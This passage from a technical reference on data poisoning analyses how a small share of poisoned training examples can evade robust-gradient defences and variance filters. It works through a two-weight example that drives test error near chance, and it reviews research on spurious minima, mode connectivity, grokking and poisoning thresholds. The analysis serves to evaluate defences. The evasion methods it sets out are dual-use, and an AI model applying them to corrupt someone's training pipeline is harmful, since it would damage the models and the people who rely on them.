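The spurious minimum at k = 7 typically fits about 992 of the 1,000 examples and has a loss of about 0.008. The network with k = 18 (36 units in all) still has a local minimum with a loss of 1, in which every unit is inactive on every example, but random starts rarely lead there.

### How common spurious minima are

Spurious minima can occur even when every unit is active on the data. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, train a student network to copy a fixed teacher network of k ReLU units with orthogonal weights. The inputs are Gaussian and they minimise the population loss directly, so there is no generalisation gap. When the student was as wide as the teacher, 0.3% of 1,000 random starts ended at a spurious minimum for k = 6, 34.6% for k = 10 and 94% for k = 20.

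However, the losses at these minima were small, averaging 0.033 for k = 20, compared with about 3.4 for the best constant prediction. The stuck students therefore explained about 99% of the variance in the teacher's output. Only the size of the resulting loss matters to a defender, not how often training gets stuck.

In this setting, adding a unit or two to the student makes spurious minima much easier to avoid. Safran and Shamir found none in networks of up to 20 units once the student had at least two extra units. In *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026) ran 10,000 random starts against a 17-unit teacher. The global minimum was reached by 13% at width 17, 59% at width 18 and 99.6% at width 19. In the spurious minima they describe, some student units point away from the teacher's units and the rest compensate, so the gradient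 vanishes. One extra unit removes the minima with a single reversed unit, but some with two or more remain. *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) proves that one or two extra units turn certain symmetric families of spurious minima into saddles.

Widening the student network does not always remove spurious minima. Zimmermann and colleagues construct a teacher with three units and two-dimensional inputs whose spurious minima persist at every student width from three upwards. Adding a trainable linear connection from input to output removes them, at least among students with non-negative output weights. Ding and colleagues study networks of any depth and width with smooth activations such as the sigmoid, provided that the last hidden layer has at least two units. They show that if the input dimension is small compared with the square root of the number of examples,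 some choice of targets creates a spurious minimum. These targets have measure zero in the general theorem, but positive measure for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer and one-dimensional inputs.

These examples show that spurious minima exist, but such minima may still occupy little of the parameter space. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks Have a Favorable Loss Landscape* (Karhadkar, Murray and colleagues, 2023) divides the parameter space of a two-layer network into regions according to which units are active on which examples. Let J be the matrix whose rows are the derivatives of the n predictions with respect to the weights, and let r be the vector of prediction errors. For squared error, the gradient is Jᵀr. If J has rank n in a region, the gradient can be zero there only when r = 0, so every smooth critical point in that region fits the data perfectly. The paper proves that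 J has full rank in all but a small fraction of regions if the number of first-layer weights is at least n and the width exceeds a modest logarithmic term. This guarantee does not apply to the construction of Brutzkus and colleagues, where every unit is inactive on at least one example, which gives J a row of zeros.

However, a robust-gradient defence needs more than full rank. At a γ-stationary point, the same formula gives a loss of at most γ²/(2s²), where s is the smallest singular value of J. Rank n guarantees only that s is above zero. If s = 0.001 and γ = 0.14, the bound allows a loss of 9,800.

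Weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, greatly increases the width needed for most regions to be free of spurious minima. *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization* (Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues, 2025) shows that this width is of order min(nᵈ, 2ⁿ) for n examples in d dimensions. With 100 examples in 10 dimensions, that is about 10²⁰ units, compared with about 10 without weight decay.

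### Why random starts do not settle the matter

There is fairly good evidence that ordinary training from a random start seldom stops at a poor point. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *SGD Converges to Global Minimum in Deep Learning via Star-Convex Path*, trained three kinds of image network on CIFAR-10 until the training loss was close to zero. The distance to the final weights shrank in every epoch, though the loss fluctuated. After the first few epochs, the path also satisfied, on average over each epoch, the tangent inequality for convex functions, with the final weights as the minimum. Where this inequality holds for the full loss, the optimisation gap is at most the gradient norm times the remaining distance, so a small gradient implies a small gap unless that distance is large. But Zhou and colleagues looked only at runs that had succeeded, and they measured each path relative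 to its own endpoint. Boursier and colleagues cite a proof that even infinitely wide ReLU networks can converge to spurious minima if the initial weights are small enough.

More importantly, these results describe updates computed from clean data. In the two-weight model, gradient descent leaves the neighbourhood of the origin because a weak clean gradient pushes it away, and an attacker has to cancel only that weak push. Suppose that a defence guarantees an estimation error of at most b = 0.14. Wherever the clean gradient norm is below 0.14, the guarantee allows an estimate of exactly zero, at which training halts. Near the origin, these points fill a disc of radius about 0.14. If u and v start as independent Gaussian values with standard deviation 0.05, 98% of random starts fall inside it. Without an attacker, almost none of them would have ended at the origin. (With the noiseless targets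 used above, all the clean gradients are identical and a robust estimator would have almost no error. The attack needs some spread in the clean gradients, which real data have.)

Some attackers can also choose the starting point. The attacker in *On the security relevance of weights in deep learning* (2019) only reorders the initial weights, which leaves their overall statistics unchanged, and never touches the training data. This held accuracy on the handwritten digits of MNIST down to 50%, where it normally exceeds 98%. The standard contamination model does not cover this attack, so a robust gradient estimate offers no protection against it.

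## A worked example: poison that moves the model while the clean gradient stays small

At the stationary points of the previous section, an attacker can halt training with a small gradient error that cancels the weak clean gradient. A small error can also move the model. If the clean gradient is close to zero along some direction, a small but persistent error pushes the weights that way for as long as training lasts. The example below, made up for this reference, shows this with two weights. A short program can check its figures.

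### Two weights and 100 poisoned examples

A training set has 10,000 examples, of which 9,900 are clean. Half of the clean examples have input (1, 0) and label 1, and the other half have input (−1, 0) and label −1, so the second coordinate is always zero in the clean training data. At test time the second coordinate is a standard normal random number, and the label still equals the first coordinate.

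The model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and trains on the squared loss ½(w·x − y)², without weight decay. The sign of the prediction is the predicted class. Training starts at w = (1, 0), where the model classifies every training and test input correctly.

The attacker controls the other 100 examples (ε = 1%) and gives each of them the input (0, 1) and the target 10. A poisoned example has the gradient (0, w₂ − 10), which is (0, −10) at the start. A clean example has the gradient (w₁ − 1, 0), whatever w₂ is. The poison therefore contributes a gradient of size 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 to the average over the whole dataset at the start. This equals σ√ε for σ = 1, so a robust-gradient guarantee allows an error of this size.

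Suppose the defence runs a variance filter at every training step and removes examples only if the variance exceeds σ² = 1. Along w₂, 1% of the gradients are −10 and the rest are 0, so the variance is 0.01 × 0.99 × 100 = 0.99 and the filter removes nothing. It removes nothing later either, because the poisoned gradients shrink as w₂ approaches 10.

With a step size of 0.1, each step gives

w₂(t+1) = w₂(t) + 0.1 × 0.01 × (10 − w₂(t)),

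so the distance to 10 shrinks by 0.1% per step and w₂(t) = 10(1 − 0.999ᵗ). A test input goes wrong when w₂x₂ has the opposite sign to x₁ and a size above 1. The probability of this is Φ(−1/w₂), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

| Steps | w₂ | Size of the poison's mean gradient | Clean gradient | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.100 | 0 | 0% |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.090 | 0 | 14.7% |
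| 500 | 3.94 | 0.061 | 0 | 40.0% |
| 1,000 | 6.32 | 0.037 | 0 | 43.7% |
| 3,000 | 9.50 | 0.005 | 0 | 45.8% |

A classifier that guesses at random has an error of 50%. The clean gradient and the clean training loss are both exactly zero at every step, so the inference from a small gradient to a low training loss holds in this example. The inference from a low training loss to a low population loss fails, because the population loss is ½w₂², which is about 45 after 3,000 steps.

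One could object that the test inputs vary in a direction that the clean training inputs never use. The main theorem of Diakonikolas and colleagues excludes this case because it requires the training and population gradients to lie within σ√ε of each other. Here the gradients differ by w₂, which passes 0.1 at step 11. The weaker lemma about the clean training loss still applies, and the model satisfies it perfectly.

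The mismatch between training and test inputs can also arise when both come from the same distribution. If a linear model has 2,000 features and 1,000 clean training examples, there are at least 1,000 orthogonal directions in which no clean example has any component. An attacker who can inspect the clean data, as the strong contamination model allows, can place the poison along one of them. The weights will drift in the same way, and fresh inputs will have a component in that direction.

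### Choosing the filter's threshold

A threshold of σ² = 1 is far too high for these data. All the clean gradients are identical, so their true variance is zero. With σ² = 0.01, a filter would flag the poison at the first step. The poisoned examples would each score about 98 and the clean ones 0.01, so the random threshold would almost certainly remove all the poison and hardly any clean examples.

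But a single σ has to cover the direction in which the clean gradients vary most. Suppose that every clean target has a measurement error of +1 or −1, balanced so that the errors cancel out at each input. The mean clean gradient at w₁ = 1 is still zero, but the individual clean gradients now have variance 1 along w₁, so σ must be at least 1. Over the whole dataset, the variance is 0.99 along w₁, from the measurement errors, and 0.99 along w₂, from the poison. The test error changes exactly as in the table. A defender who knew the clean variance along each direction separately could detect the poison, because the clean variance along w₂ is zero.

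The constants in Sever's proof make the filter even more permissive. They give a stopping level of roughly 12σ², which would let the attacker set the target to nearly 35 and start with a pull of about 0.35.

Sever itself does worse here because it inspects the gradients only after training. If the learner trains to convergence, it reaches w₂ = 10 and fits the poison exactly, so Sever stops in its first round however small σ is. The same would happen with a network that has memorised its poison, or if the attacker had used a target of 1,000.

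### A barrier between two minima

In this example, removing the poison stops the drift but does not undo it, since the clean gradient along w₂ is zero everywhere. A nonconvex clean loss makes it possible to ask when the model would recover. Go back to the noiseless data and add the term

0.05 × (1 − cos w₂)

to the loss of every clean example. The clean loss now has a row of equally deep minima at w₂ = 0, 2π, 4π and so on, with barriers of height 0.1 between them. The only one of these minima with zero test error is w₂ = 0. The clean gradient along w₂ is 0.05 sin w₂, which is never larger than 0.05 in size.

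The clean examples now resist the drift on the way up each barrier. The net push on w₂ is

0.01 × (10 − w₂) − 0.99 × 0.05 sin w₂.

On the first climb, this is smallest near w₂ = 1.77, where it is still about 0.034. The model therefore crosses the top of the first barrier, at w₂ = π, after about 660 steps. The clean gradient then pushes w₂ in the same direction as the poison, and the model passes 2π after about 1,050 steps. On the next climb, w₂ is already close to the poison's target, so the poison is too weak to push it over the barrier, and w₂ settles at about 6.95. If the defender then finds and removes the poison, training on the clean data alone returns w₂ to 2π, or 6.28, where it stays. The test error there is Φ(−1/(2π)), or 43.7%.

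The clean gradient never exceeds 0.05. The final model has zero clean gradient and the lowest possible clean training loss, so more training on clean data does not help. If the poison is removed after 600 steps, when w₂ is about 2.8, the model returns to 0 and recovers completely. If it is removed after 700 steps, when w₂ is about 3.5, the model goes to 2π instead.

Whether the attack works depends on how steep the barrier is. If the clean gradient peaked at 0.09 instead of 0.05, the model would stop at about w₂ = 1.3, well short of the top, and would return to w₂ = 0 once the poison was removed.

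### The general rule

Write g for the clean gradient at the current weights and e for the error of the robust estimate, with ‖e‖ ≤ b. A training step is

w(t+1) = w(t) − η(g + e).

If ‖g‖ is greater than b, the estimate always has a positive component along g, so a small enough step reduces the clean loss whatever the attacker does. If ‖g‖ is less than b, an attacker who controls e can cancel g and use the remaining b − ‖g‖ to push in any direction. With small enough steps, the clean loss can therefore rise only where the clean gradient is smaller than b. A robust estimator guarantees only that the clean gradient is no larger than about b at the end of training, so training can end in the region where the attacker controls the direction of the update.

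The same formula gives the distance. Over T steps in a region where the clean gradient is at most G, with G less than b, the attacker can move the model at least η(b − G)T in a chosen direction, and at most η(b + G)T. If G is much smaller than b, both are close to ηbT. With η = b = 0.1 and T = 3,000, that is 30 units. If the step size changes during training, the sum of the step sizes replaces ηT, so the small steps late in a typical run contribute little.

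This is a worst case over all errors of size b, and an attacker may not be able to cause every such error in a particular estimator. In the two-weight example, the attacker did cause an error of σ√ε in the direction that mattered.

### Attackers who adapt and attackers who cannot

The poison in the example moved w₂ to 9.5 in 3,000 steps, less than a third of the 30 units that the rule allows. It fell short of that limit because the gradient of the squared loss on a poisoned example shrinks as the model fits it, and the attacker had fixed the target in advance.

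That restriction is part of the strong contamination model, in which the attacker cannot intervene once training begins. He can simulate the whole run beforehand and choose the poison accordingly, but he has to use the same poisoned examples at every step.

An attacker who can choose new gradients at each step, like the Byzantine workers in distributed training described earlier, does not have this problem. He could always report the gradient for a target 10 units ahead of the current w₂. The pull would then stay at 0.1, and w₂ would reach 30 after 3,000 steps. This barely matters in the flat version of the example, where test error rises only from 45.8% to 48.7%. It matters more with barriers, because the attacker crosses the first one after about 480 steps instead of 660 and can keep crossing them until the model is in the basin he wants. He can then send honest gradients, and training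 on the clean data will take the model to the bottom of that basin.

An adaptive attacker can always send the gradients that the fixed poison would have produced, so it can defeat any defence that the fixed poison defeats. The fixed poison doesn't always defeat the defences that an adaptive attacker can, so an experiment with fixed poisoned examples may understate what a malicious worker could do.

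### Low-loss paths in real networks

The example depends on a path from a good model to a bad one along which the clean gradient stays below b. Research on mode connectivity gives some evidence about such paths. It studies whether a path of low loss joins two modes, which are minima that training finds.

Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, trained pairs of networks from different random starts, joined each pair with a path of two straight segments, and trained the position of the bend to minimise the average training loss at random points along the path. Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, used a method from chemistry in which they placed a chain of intermediate models between two minima, let each one move downhill at right angles to the chain, and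 added more models wherever the loss between neighbours was high. The table gives results for CIFAR-10. The highest loss and the highest test error on a path can occur at different points.

| Network | Source | Training loss at the ends | Highest training loss on the path | Test error at the ends | Highest test error on the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | Draxler and colleagues | 0.016 | 0.032 | 8.5% | 8.9% |
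| DenseNet-40-12 | Draxler and colleagues | 0.0008 | 0.0046 | 5.6% | 6.0% |
| VGG-16, bent path | Garipov and colleagues | 0.04 | 0.045 | 6.9–7.0% | 7.3% |
| VGG-16, straight line | Garipov and colleagues | 0.04 | 2.57 | 6.9–7.0% | 90% |
| Wide ResNet, bent path | Garipov and colleagues | 0.033–0.035 | 0.037 | 4.5–4.6% | 10.4% |

The VGG-16 figures allow a rough comparison with the drift rule. The two networks are about 50 units apart, and the bent path between them is 1.83 times as long as the straight line, or roughly 92 units. With η = b = 0.1 and a negligible clean gradient, an attacker could cover that distance in about 9,200 steps, or 23 to 24 passes through the 50,000 training images at 128 images per step. The loss varies by only about 0.02 along the bent path. On the straight line, it rises by about 2.5 within 25 units of one end, so the slope must exceed 0.1 somewhere, and an attacker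 limited to b = 0.1 could not follow it. These figures don't show how steep the loss is in directions away from the path, and the value of b for such a network is a guess.

The test error barely changes along most of these paths, so they connect good models to other good models. On the Wide ResNet path, however, the test error rises to more than twice its value at the ends, although the network classifies every training example correctly along the entire path. This is only one path, and a smooth curve between the same two networks keeps the test error at or below 4.8%. Still, the Wide ResNet path shows that a nearly constant training loss does not by itself keep the test error constant.

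Two models with the same error rate can also make different mistakes. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) stresses that models along connecting paths make different predictions on test inputs. In the ResNets and DenseNets of Draxler and colleagues, any two minima had at most 70% of their misclassified test images in common. For ResNet-20, with 850 errors on 10,000 test images, this means one network gets at least about 250 images wrong that the other gets right. An attacker who wants one particular image misclassified may therefore only need to move the model along a path to another good model, and this kind of damage would not show up in the test error.

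To cause high test error, an attacker needs a path to a bad minimum. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, found such minima by training networks on the correct data plus extra examples with wrong labels. The resulting networks fitted the correct data but did poorly on the test set. The regions of low loss around these minima were usually much smaller than those around ordinary minima, which may explain why unaided training does not end up there. Their small size offers less protection against an attacker who steers training toward them.

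The general results do not establish whether a gentle path leads from a good minimum to one of these. *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets* (2019) points out that the experiments cover only typical minima found by gradient-based training, and constructs an overparameterised two-layer network in which some minima have no low-loss path between them. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) finds low-loss paths in a broader range of architectures, again between trained models. *Model Merging* (2026) notes that the theoretical results on connected low-loss regions do not amount to a general theorem for arbitrary deep networks.

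### When test accuracy changes after the training data are fitted

Grokking, in which a network fits its training set early but generalises only much later, is better evidence that a network can move between bad and good solutions while it keeps fitting the training data. In *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022), a small transformer with about 400,000 parameters, trained without weight decay, learned division modulo 97 from half of all possible equations. Its training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half barely improved until step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. The validation loss rose for most of the first 100,000 steps before it began to fall.

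*Omnigrok* (2022) attributes grokking to a mismatch between the training and test losses. As the norm of the weights grows, the training loss falls to a low level and stays there, while the test loss falls and then rises. The flat version of the two-weight example has a simpler form of this mismatch, because the clean training loss is constant in w₂ and the test loss is a parabola.

Power and colleagues observed a move from low to high test accuracy, and an attacker wants the opposite. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) produced it in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. They took a network that had already generalised and continued to train it, with weight decay, on a much smaller dataset. Its test accuracy fell from perfect to low, which they call ungrokking. In their explanation, the network can fit the data either by a general rule or by memorising each example, and weight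 decay favours whichever needs smaller weights for equally confident answers. Memorising needs larger weights as the dataset grows and the rule does not, so weight decay favours memorising below a critical dataset size.

That result suggests an attack that only removes data. If a training set is just above the critical size, removing 1% of it could put it below. But the attacker would need luck, because most datasets are not within 1% of the critical size. Near that size, Varma and colleagues also found networks that settled at intermediate test accuracy, 83% in one case.

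In more recent experiments, a network got worse without any change in the data. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, trained a three-layer network on a subset of MNIST for ten million steps without weight decay. The subset had 1,000 images, according to their follow-up, *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026). Test accuracy peaked at around one million steps and then collapsed, while training accuracy stayed essentially perfect. The first paper's abstract describes the collapse as a return to chance, but the caption of its MNIST plot gives a final accuracy of 0.5, five times the chance level for ten digits. The follow-up reports the same pattern in a transformer trained on modular addition and in a GPT-2 model trained on a synthetic reasoning task. Adding weight decay to the MNIST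 run reduced the decline.

So even without an attacker, a network can go from a good solution to a much worse one while fitting its training data throughout. It is unclear how far this applies to ordinary training. *Omnigrok* found only weak grokking on realistic data such as MNIST and film reviews, and needed a slightly non-standard set-up to get it. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) objects that grokking typically appears only on small algorithmic datasets.

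Perfect training accuracy also does not guarantee a small gradient. The network can still lower a cross-entropy loss by becoming more confident, and weight decay adds a gradient of its own. Some of the movement in these runs therefore comes from the training gradient, whereas the movement in the two-weight example relies on the attacker's error.

None of these experiments tracks the clean gradient norm during a poisoned run, so they don't show whether the drift in the two-weight example also happens in a large network. Experimenters who plant the poison know which examples are clean, so they could measure this directly by logging the gradient norm over the clean examples alone, the error of the robust estimate and the clean test error at regular intervals. If the same drift occurred, the clean test error would rise while the clean gradient norm stayed below the estimation error.

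## Networks trained to fit the clean data and fail on the test data

The two-weight model was built to have bad minima, but ordinary image networks have them too. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, found some by training networks to do well on the training set and badly on other data.

### Training a network to be wrong on new images

Huang and colleagues minimise a weighted sum of two losses:

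L(w) = (1 − β) · [average of −ln p(x, y) over the training set] + β · [average of −ln(1 − p(x, y)) over the poison set]

Here p(x, y) is the probability that the network gives to the correct label y of image x. The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The second, the reverse cross-entropy, is close to zero when the network gives the correct label almost no probability. The poison set contains fresh examples from the same distribution as the training set. The poison factor β is the share of each batch that comes from the poison set.

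An attacker who can only submit data cannot change the loss function, but can get much the same effect with wrong labels. The probability of any one wrong label is at most 1 − p(x, y), so the reverse cross-entropy, −ln(1 − p(x, y)), is never larger than the ordinary cross-entropy for that wrong label. A network that fits the poison images with wrong labels therefore also has a small reverse cross-entropy on them. With two classes, the reverse cross-entropy equals the ordinary cross-entropy for the flipped label.

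Their main experiment used Street View House Numbers (SVHN), a set of photographed digits with about 531,000 extra images that served as a source of poison. They trained the image network ResNet-18 twice, with the same initial weights and settings apart from β. Both networks classified 100% of the training images correctly, but the ordinary one reached 97.1% accuracy on the test images and the poisoned one 28.2%. Random guessing among the ten digits would give about 10%.

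The poisoned network's test error of 71.8% implies a population loss of at least 0.718 × 0.693, or about 0.5. Its clean training loss is close to zero, so almost all of this is generalisation gap. Huang and colleagues do not report gradient norms, but a cross-entropy gradient vanishes as the loss on each example goes to zero, unless the outputs become extremely sensitive to the weights. Both networks would therefore satisfy a guarantee of a small clean gradient, even though the poisoned network's low training loss does not translate into a low population loss.

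### Bad minima along the training path

Huang and colleagues also asked whether such minima lie in a remote part of parameter space. They trained a small network on the swiss roll, a toy problem with two classes of points arranged in a spiral, and saved the weights after every tenth pass through the data. They then restarted training from each saved set of weights with the poisoned loss. Near every one, they found minima with almost perfect training accuracy and a test accuracy below 53%, compared with 50% for guessing and 98.5% at the end of the ordinary run.

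The claim that these minima are near the training path rests on a plot made with t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional points to two dimensions. This method tends to keep neighbours together but distorts distances, so we can't use the plot to judge how far the weights had to move. The plot also doesn't show how steep the clean loss is along the way, which determines whether an attacker with a small gradient error could follow the same path. Still, with enough poison, a bad minimum was available at every stage of training.

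In the good networks, the boundary that divides the plane into classes stays well away from the training points, while in the bad ones many training points lie on small islands of the right class surrounded by the wrong class, or at the tips of narrow peninsulas.

Ordinary training does not end up at parameters that fit the clean data but fail on the test data, and the choice of optimiser seems to matter little. Huang and colleagues trained the same image network on CIFAR-10 with 13 methods, two of which do not use gradients. All 13 trained networks did far better on test images than a linear model whose inputs are pixel values and products of pairs of pixels. That linear model has 298,369 parameters and fits all 50,000 training images, but it gets only 49% of the test images right, compared with 92% for a ResNet-18 with slightly fewer parameters. Huang and colleagues conclude that the bias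 towards good minima comes largely from the shape of the loss.

### Basin volume

Their explanation is that good minima take up far more of parameter space than bad ones, so a search that is partly random almost always lands in a good one. This is often called the volume hypothesis. To test it, they estimate the size of a minimum's "basin", which they define as the surrounding set of points where the training loss is below 0.1. This differs from the earlier sense of "basin", and "basin volume" below means the size of this set.

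They estimate it as follows:

1. Pick a random direction φ in the n-dimensional parameter space.
2. Move away from the minimum in that direction until the training loss reaches 0.1, and record the distance r(φ).
3. Repeat for 3,000 directions, average r(φ)ⁿ, and multiply by the volume of the n-dimensional ball of radius 1.

On SVHN, the basins of the good minima had volumes at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger than those of the bad minima. Most of this difference comes from the number of dimensions. In a network with 269,722 parameters, like the ResNet-18 that Huang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a region only 9% wider in every direction has 1.09²⁶⁹⁷²² ≈ 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ times the volume. A region twice as wide would have a volume about 81,000 orders of magnitude larger.

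If the longest of the 3,000 distances is 1% longer than the next, its n-th power is more than 1,000 orders of magnitude larger, so the average depends almost entirely on that one distance. Fan and colleagues point out this weakness. They also note that the method counts only points that a straight line from the minimum can reach without leaving the low-loss region. The full region is often infinitely large because of the rescalings described earlier.

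In one simple case, rescaling does not affect the estimate. Fan and colleagues calculate the basin volume for a model whose prediction depends only on the product of two weights, like the uv model used earlier. Unlike the gradient norm, the volume is the same at (1, 1) and (3, 1/3), because multiplying one weight by c and dividing the other by c maps straight lines to straight lines and preserves area. But for a ReLU unit with 100 incoming and 10 outgoing weights, doubling the incoming weights and halving the outgoing ones multiplies the volume by 2⁹⁰, or about 10²⁷, unless the method adjusts for the scale of the weights.

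Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, avoid the infinite volumes by measuring the probability that a random initialisation falls inside the region. They too found smaller volumes for poisoned networks that generalise badly, so the difference is less likely to be an artefact of the earlier method.

It is less certain whether volume steers ordinary training. In one experiment that supports the idea, Huang and colleagues trained networks to separate rings of red and blue points. When they moved the rings so close together that the natural circular boundary became sensitive to small changes in the weights, training from random starts no longer found the circle. But tests that draw weights at random until they fit the training set have produced conflicting results. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko,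 2026) traces the conflict to differences in the amount of training data. In its experiments on networks with binary weights, gradient training generally generalised better than random sampling, but the advantage tended to shrink as the training set grew. Volume alone may therefore explain more of the good generalisation on large datasets than on small ones.

### Flatness as a test of quality

If bad minima are small and sharp, a defender might be able to recognise them by their basin volume. Fan and colleagues repeated the measurement on fully connected networks trained on 6,000 images from MNIST or 5,000 from CIFAR-10, using 500 random directions per network. Adding mislabelled images equal to about 3% of the original training set made the basin volume noticeably smaller, except on CIFAR-10, where a small number of mislabelled images did not shrink the volume for some random seeds. The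 researchers attribute this to the network's low test accuracy and to errors in the estimate.

A smaller volume need not mean much lower test accuracy. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) added mislabelled examples equal to 3% of the training set, and the test accuracy of their MNIST networks fell by at most 0.05 percentage points. The two experiments used different networks and different amounts of data, so the comparison is rough.

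Extra data with correct labels also shrinks the volume. Fan and colleagues trained some networks on 60 MNIST images and others on all 60,000, then measured both kinds of basin volume using the loss on the same 60 images, which both groups of networks fit. The networks trained on all 60,000 images had smaller volumes and a test accuracy of 97.7%, compared with 67.5% for those trained on 60. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding accuracies were 52.8% and 19.7%.

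Fan and colleagues suggest that many sharp minima generalise badly and a few generalise very well. A small dataset rules out few parameter settings, so training on it finds one of the large regions of settings that remain. Each added example rules out more settings, so the region that training found before shrinks or disappears. Mislabelled data shrinks this region more than the same amount of correct data, but either can make it small.

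Flatness remains informative when the training data are held fixed. Fan and colleagues found that smaller batches led to larger basin volumes and higher test accuracy on MNIST. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which minimises the highest loss in a small neighbourhood of the weights, also gave larger volumes and modestly better accuracy. But when they reproduced grokking in modular arithmetic, the volume fell steadily while test accuracy rose. So we can't rank two models by flatness if they learned from different data, as poisoned and clean models do by definition.

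A defender would also struggle to measure the right volume, because the volumes above refer to the loss on clean data and the defender does not know which examples are clean. Measuring the error directly on a few trusted examples kept out of training is simpler. An accuracy measured on 100 images has a standard error of at most five percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish 97.1% from 28.2%. An attacker who controls 1% of the held-out examples can shift the measured error by at most one further point. This check can reveal a bad model, but the defender would still need a way to find a good one.

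### Why a small volume does not stop an attacker

The SVHN result proves that a bad minimum exists and that gradient descent can find it, but it gives little evidence about what an attacker with 1% of the data could do. Huang and colleagues do not state the value of β for that network, and nothing in their method keeps it small. They also had more extra images available than SVHN has ordinary training images, and they did not have to get past a filter or robust gradient estimate. These limitations don't matter for their aim, which was to understand why networks generalise.

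For the same reason, their account of why ordinary training avoids bad minima does not apply to an attacker. Gradient descent does not search at random, so the volume of a region hardly matters once something pushes the parameters toward it. For example, take the losses ½‖w‖² and 2‖w‖² in n dimensions. The region where the loss is below 0.1 is half as wide for the second, so its volume is smaller by a factor of 2ⁿ, or 81,000 orders of magnitude for 269,722 parameters. Yet with a step size of 0.1, gradient descent reaches the smaller region sooner, because each step shrinks the distance to the minimum by 40% on the second loss and by 10% on the first.

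Any protection must come from the training path, along which the poison's gradient has to outweigh the clean gradient, as in the two-weight example. Huang and colleagues achieved this with a large amount of poison. Whether a small fraction of poisoned data can do the same is an empirical question, separate from what happens once the model reaches parameters that fail on the test data.

### Reaching a bad model and holding it there

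Suppose that the model is at some parameter setting w with high test error. For training to stay there, the average gradient over all the examples must be zero. If the attacker controls a share ε of them, this requires

(1 − ε) · g_clean(w) + ε · g_poison(w) = 0,

where g_clean and g_poison are the average gradients of the clean and the poisoned examples at w. Rearranging gives g_poison = −((1 − ε)/ε) · g_clean. With ε = 1%, the poisoned examples need an average gradient 99 times as large as the clean one, in the opposite direction. That is the kind of outlier a robust gradient estimator looks for. By the general rule in the previous section, an estimation error of at most b stops the attacker from holding the model anywhere the clean gradient is larger than b.

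At a bad minimum of the clean loss, g_clean is zero, so the attacker has to get the model there but doesn't need the poisoned examples to cancel a clean gradient and hold it there. In the poisoned SVHN network, both terms of the loss are close to zero, so the clean and poisoned examples each have almost no gradient. The clean gradient would stay small if the poison were deleted and training continued. If the poison had been holding the model at a point with a nonzero clean gradient, training on the clean data would move the model away as soon as the poison was deleted.

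Gradient descent may not stay at a bad minimum if the minimum is sharp. Along a direction where the loss has curvature λ, each step of size η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ. If λ is greater than 2/η, the distance grows with every step, so with a step size of 0.1, a minimum with curvature above 20 is unstable. A defender might therefore move a model out of a sharp bad minimum by continuing to train on clean data with a larger step size, but the model is not guaranteed to settle in a good one. The next section covers experiments that train on random labels before the clean data, which give some idea of how well continued training repairs a bad start.

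### How much poison it takes to hold a model

*Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) studies attacks that try to lower overall test accuracy by steering training toward a particular parameter setting w. In the paper, w is called poisoning reachable if some set of poisoned examples makes the average gradient at w zero. Despite the name, this condition ensures only that training stays at w once it is there. That hardly matters for convex losses, where training can find the global minimum, but for a neural network the condition does not guarantee that training will ever reach w.

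The paper counts poison relative to the clean data, so a budget of 3% means three poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones, or a contamination fraction of about 2.9%. The amount of poison the condition requires depends on how large a gradient one poisoned example can have. Squared error puts no limit on the gradient, so an attacker can hold a linear regression at any w with any positive amount of poison. With the logistic loss, the component of a poisoned example's gradient that pushes the weights outwards, multiplied by the norm of the weights, is m/(1 + eᵐ), where m is the example's margin. This is at most about 0.278. An example that the model classifies correctly with high confidence has almost no gradient, and one that it misclassifies pulls the weights inwards.

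If the clean data pull the weights inwards, the poison has to make up for that. Lu and colleagues show that this requires a ratio of poisoned to clean examples of at least

τ = ⟨w, g_clean(w)⟩ / 0.278,

where ⟨w, g_clean(w)⟩ is the inner product of the weights and their clean gradient. If the poisoned inputs can be arbitrarily large, a ratio of τ is also enough. If the clean data do not pull the weights inwards, any positive amount of poison will do.

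In the simplest example, the model has one weight w, and every clean example has input 1 and label +1. The model predicts the sign of w on these examples, so any negative w gets all of them wrong. At w = −1, τ is about 2.6, so the attacker needs more than two poisoned examples for each clean one. At w = −0.01, τ is only 0.018 because the model's output is so close to zero, and 1.8% as many poisoned examples as clean ones are enough to keep w there. This takes poisoned inputs of about 128 with the label −1. Each has a gradient of about 28, against 0.5 for a clean example, so a variance filter with σ = 1 would remove them.

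By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, τ is at most 3.6 · ‖g_clean‖ · ‖w‖. If the weights have norm 10 and the clean gradient has norm 0.001, the threshold is at most 3.6%, and it falls to zero as the gradient does. Lu and colleagues remark that poisoning is trivial if the clean gradient at w is exactly zero, because copies of the clean data already satisfy the condition. So the threshold offers no protection at the points where training can end under a robust-gradient defence.

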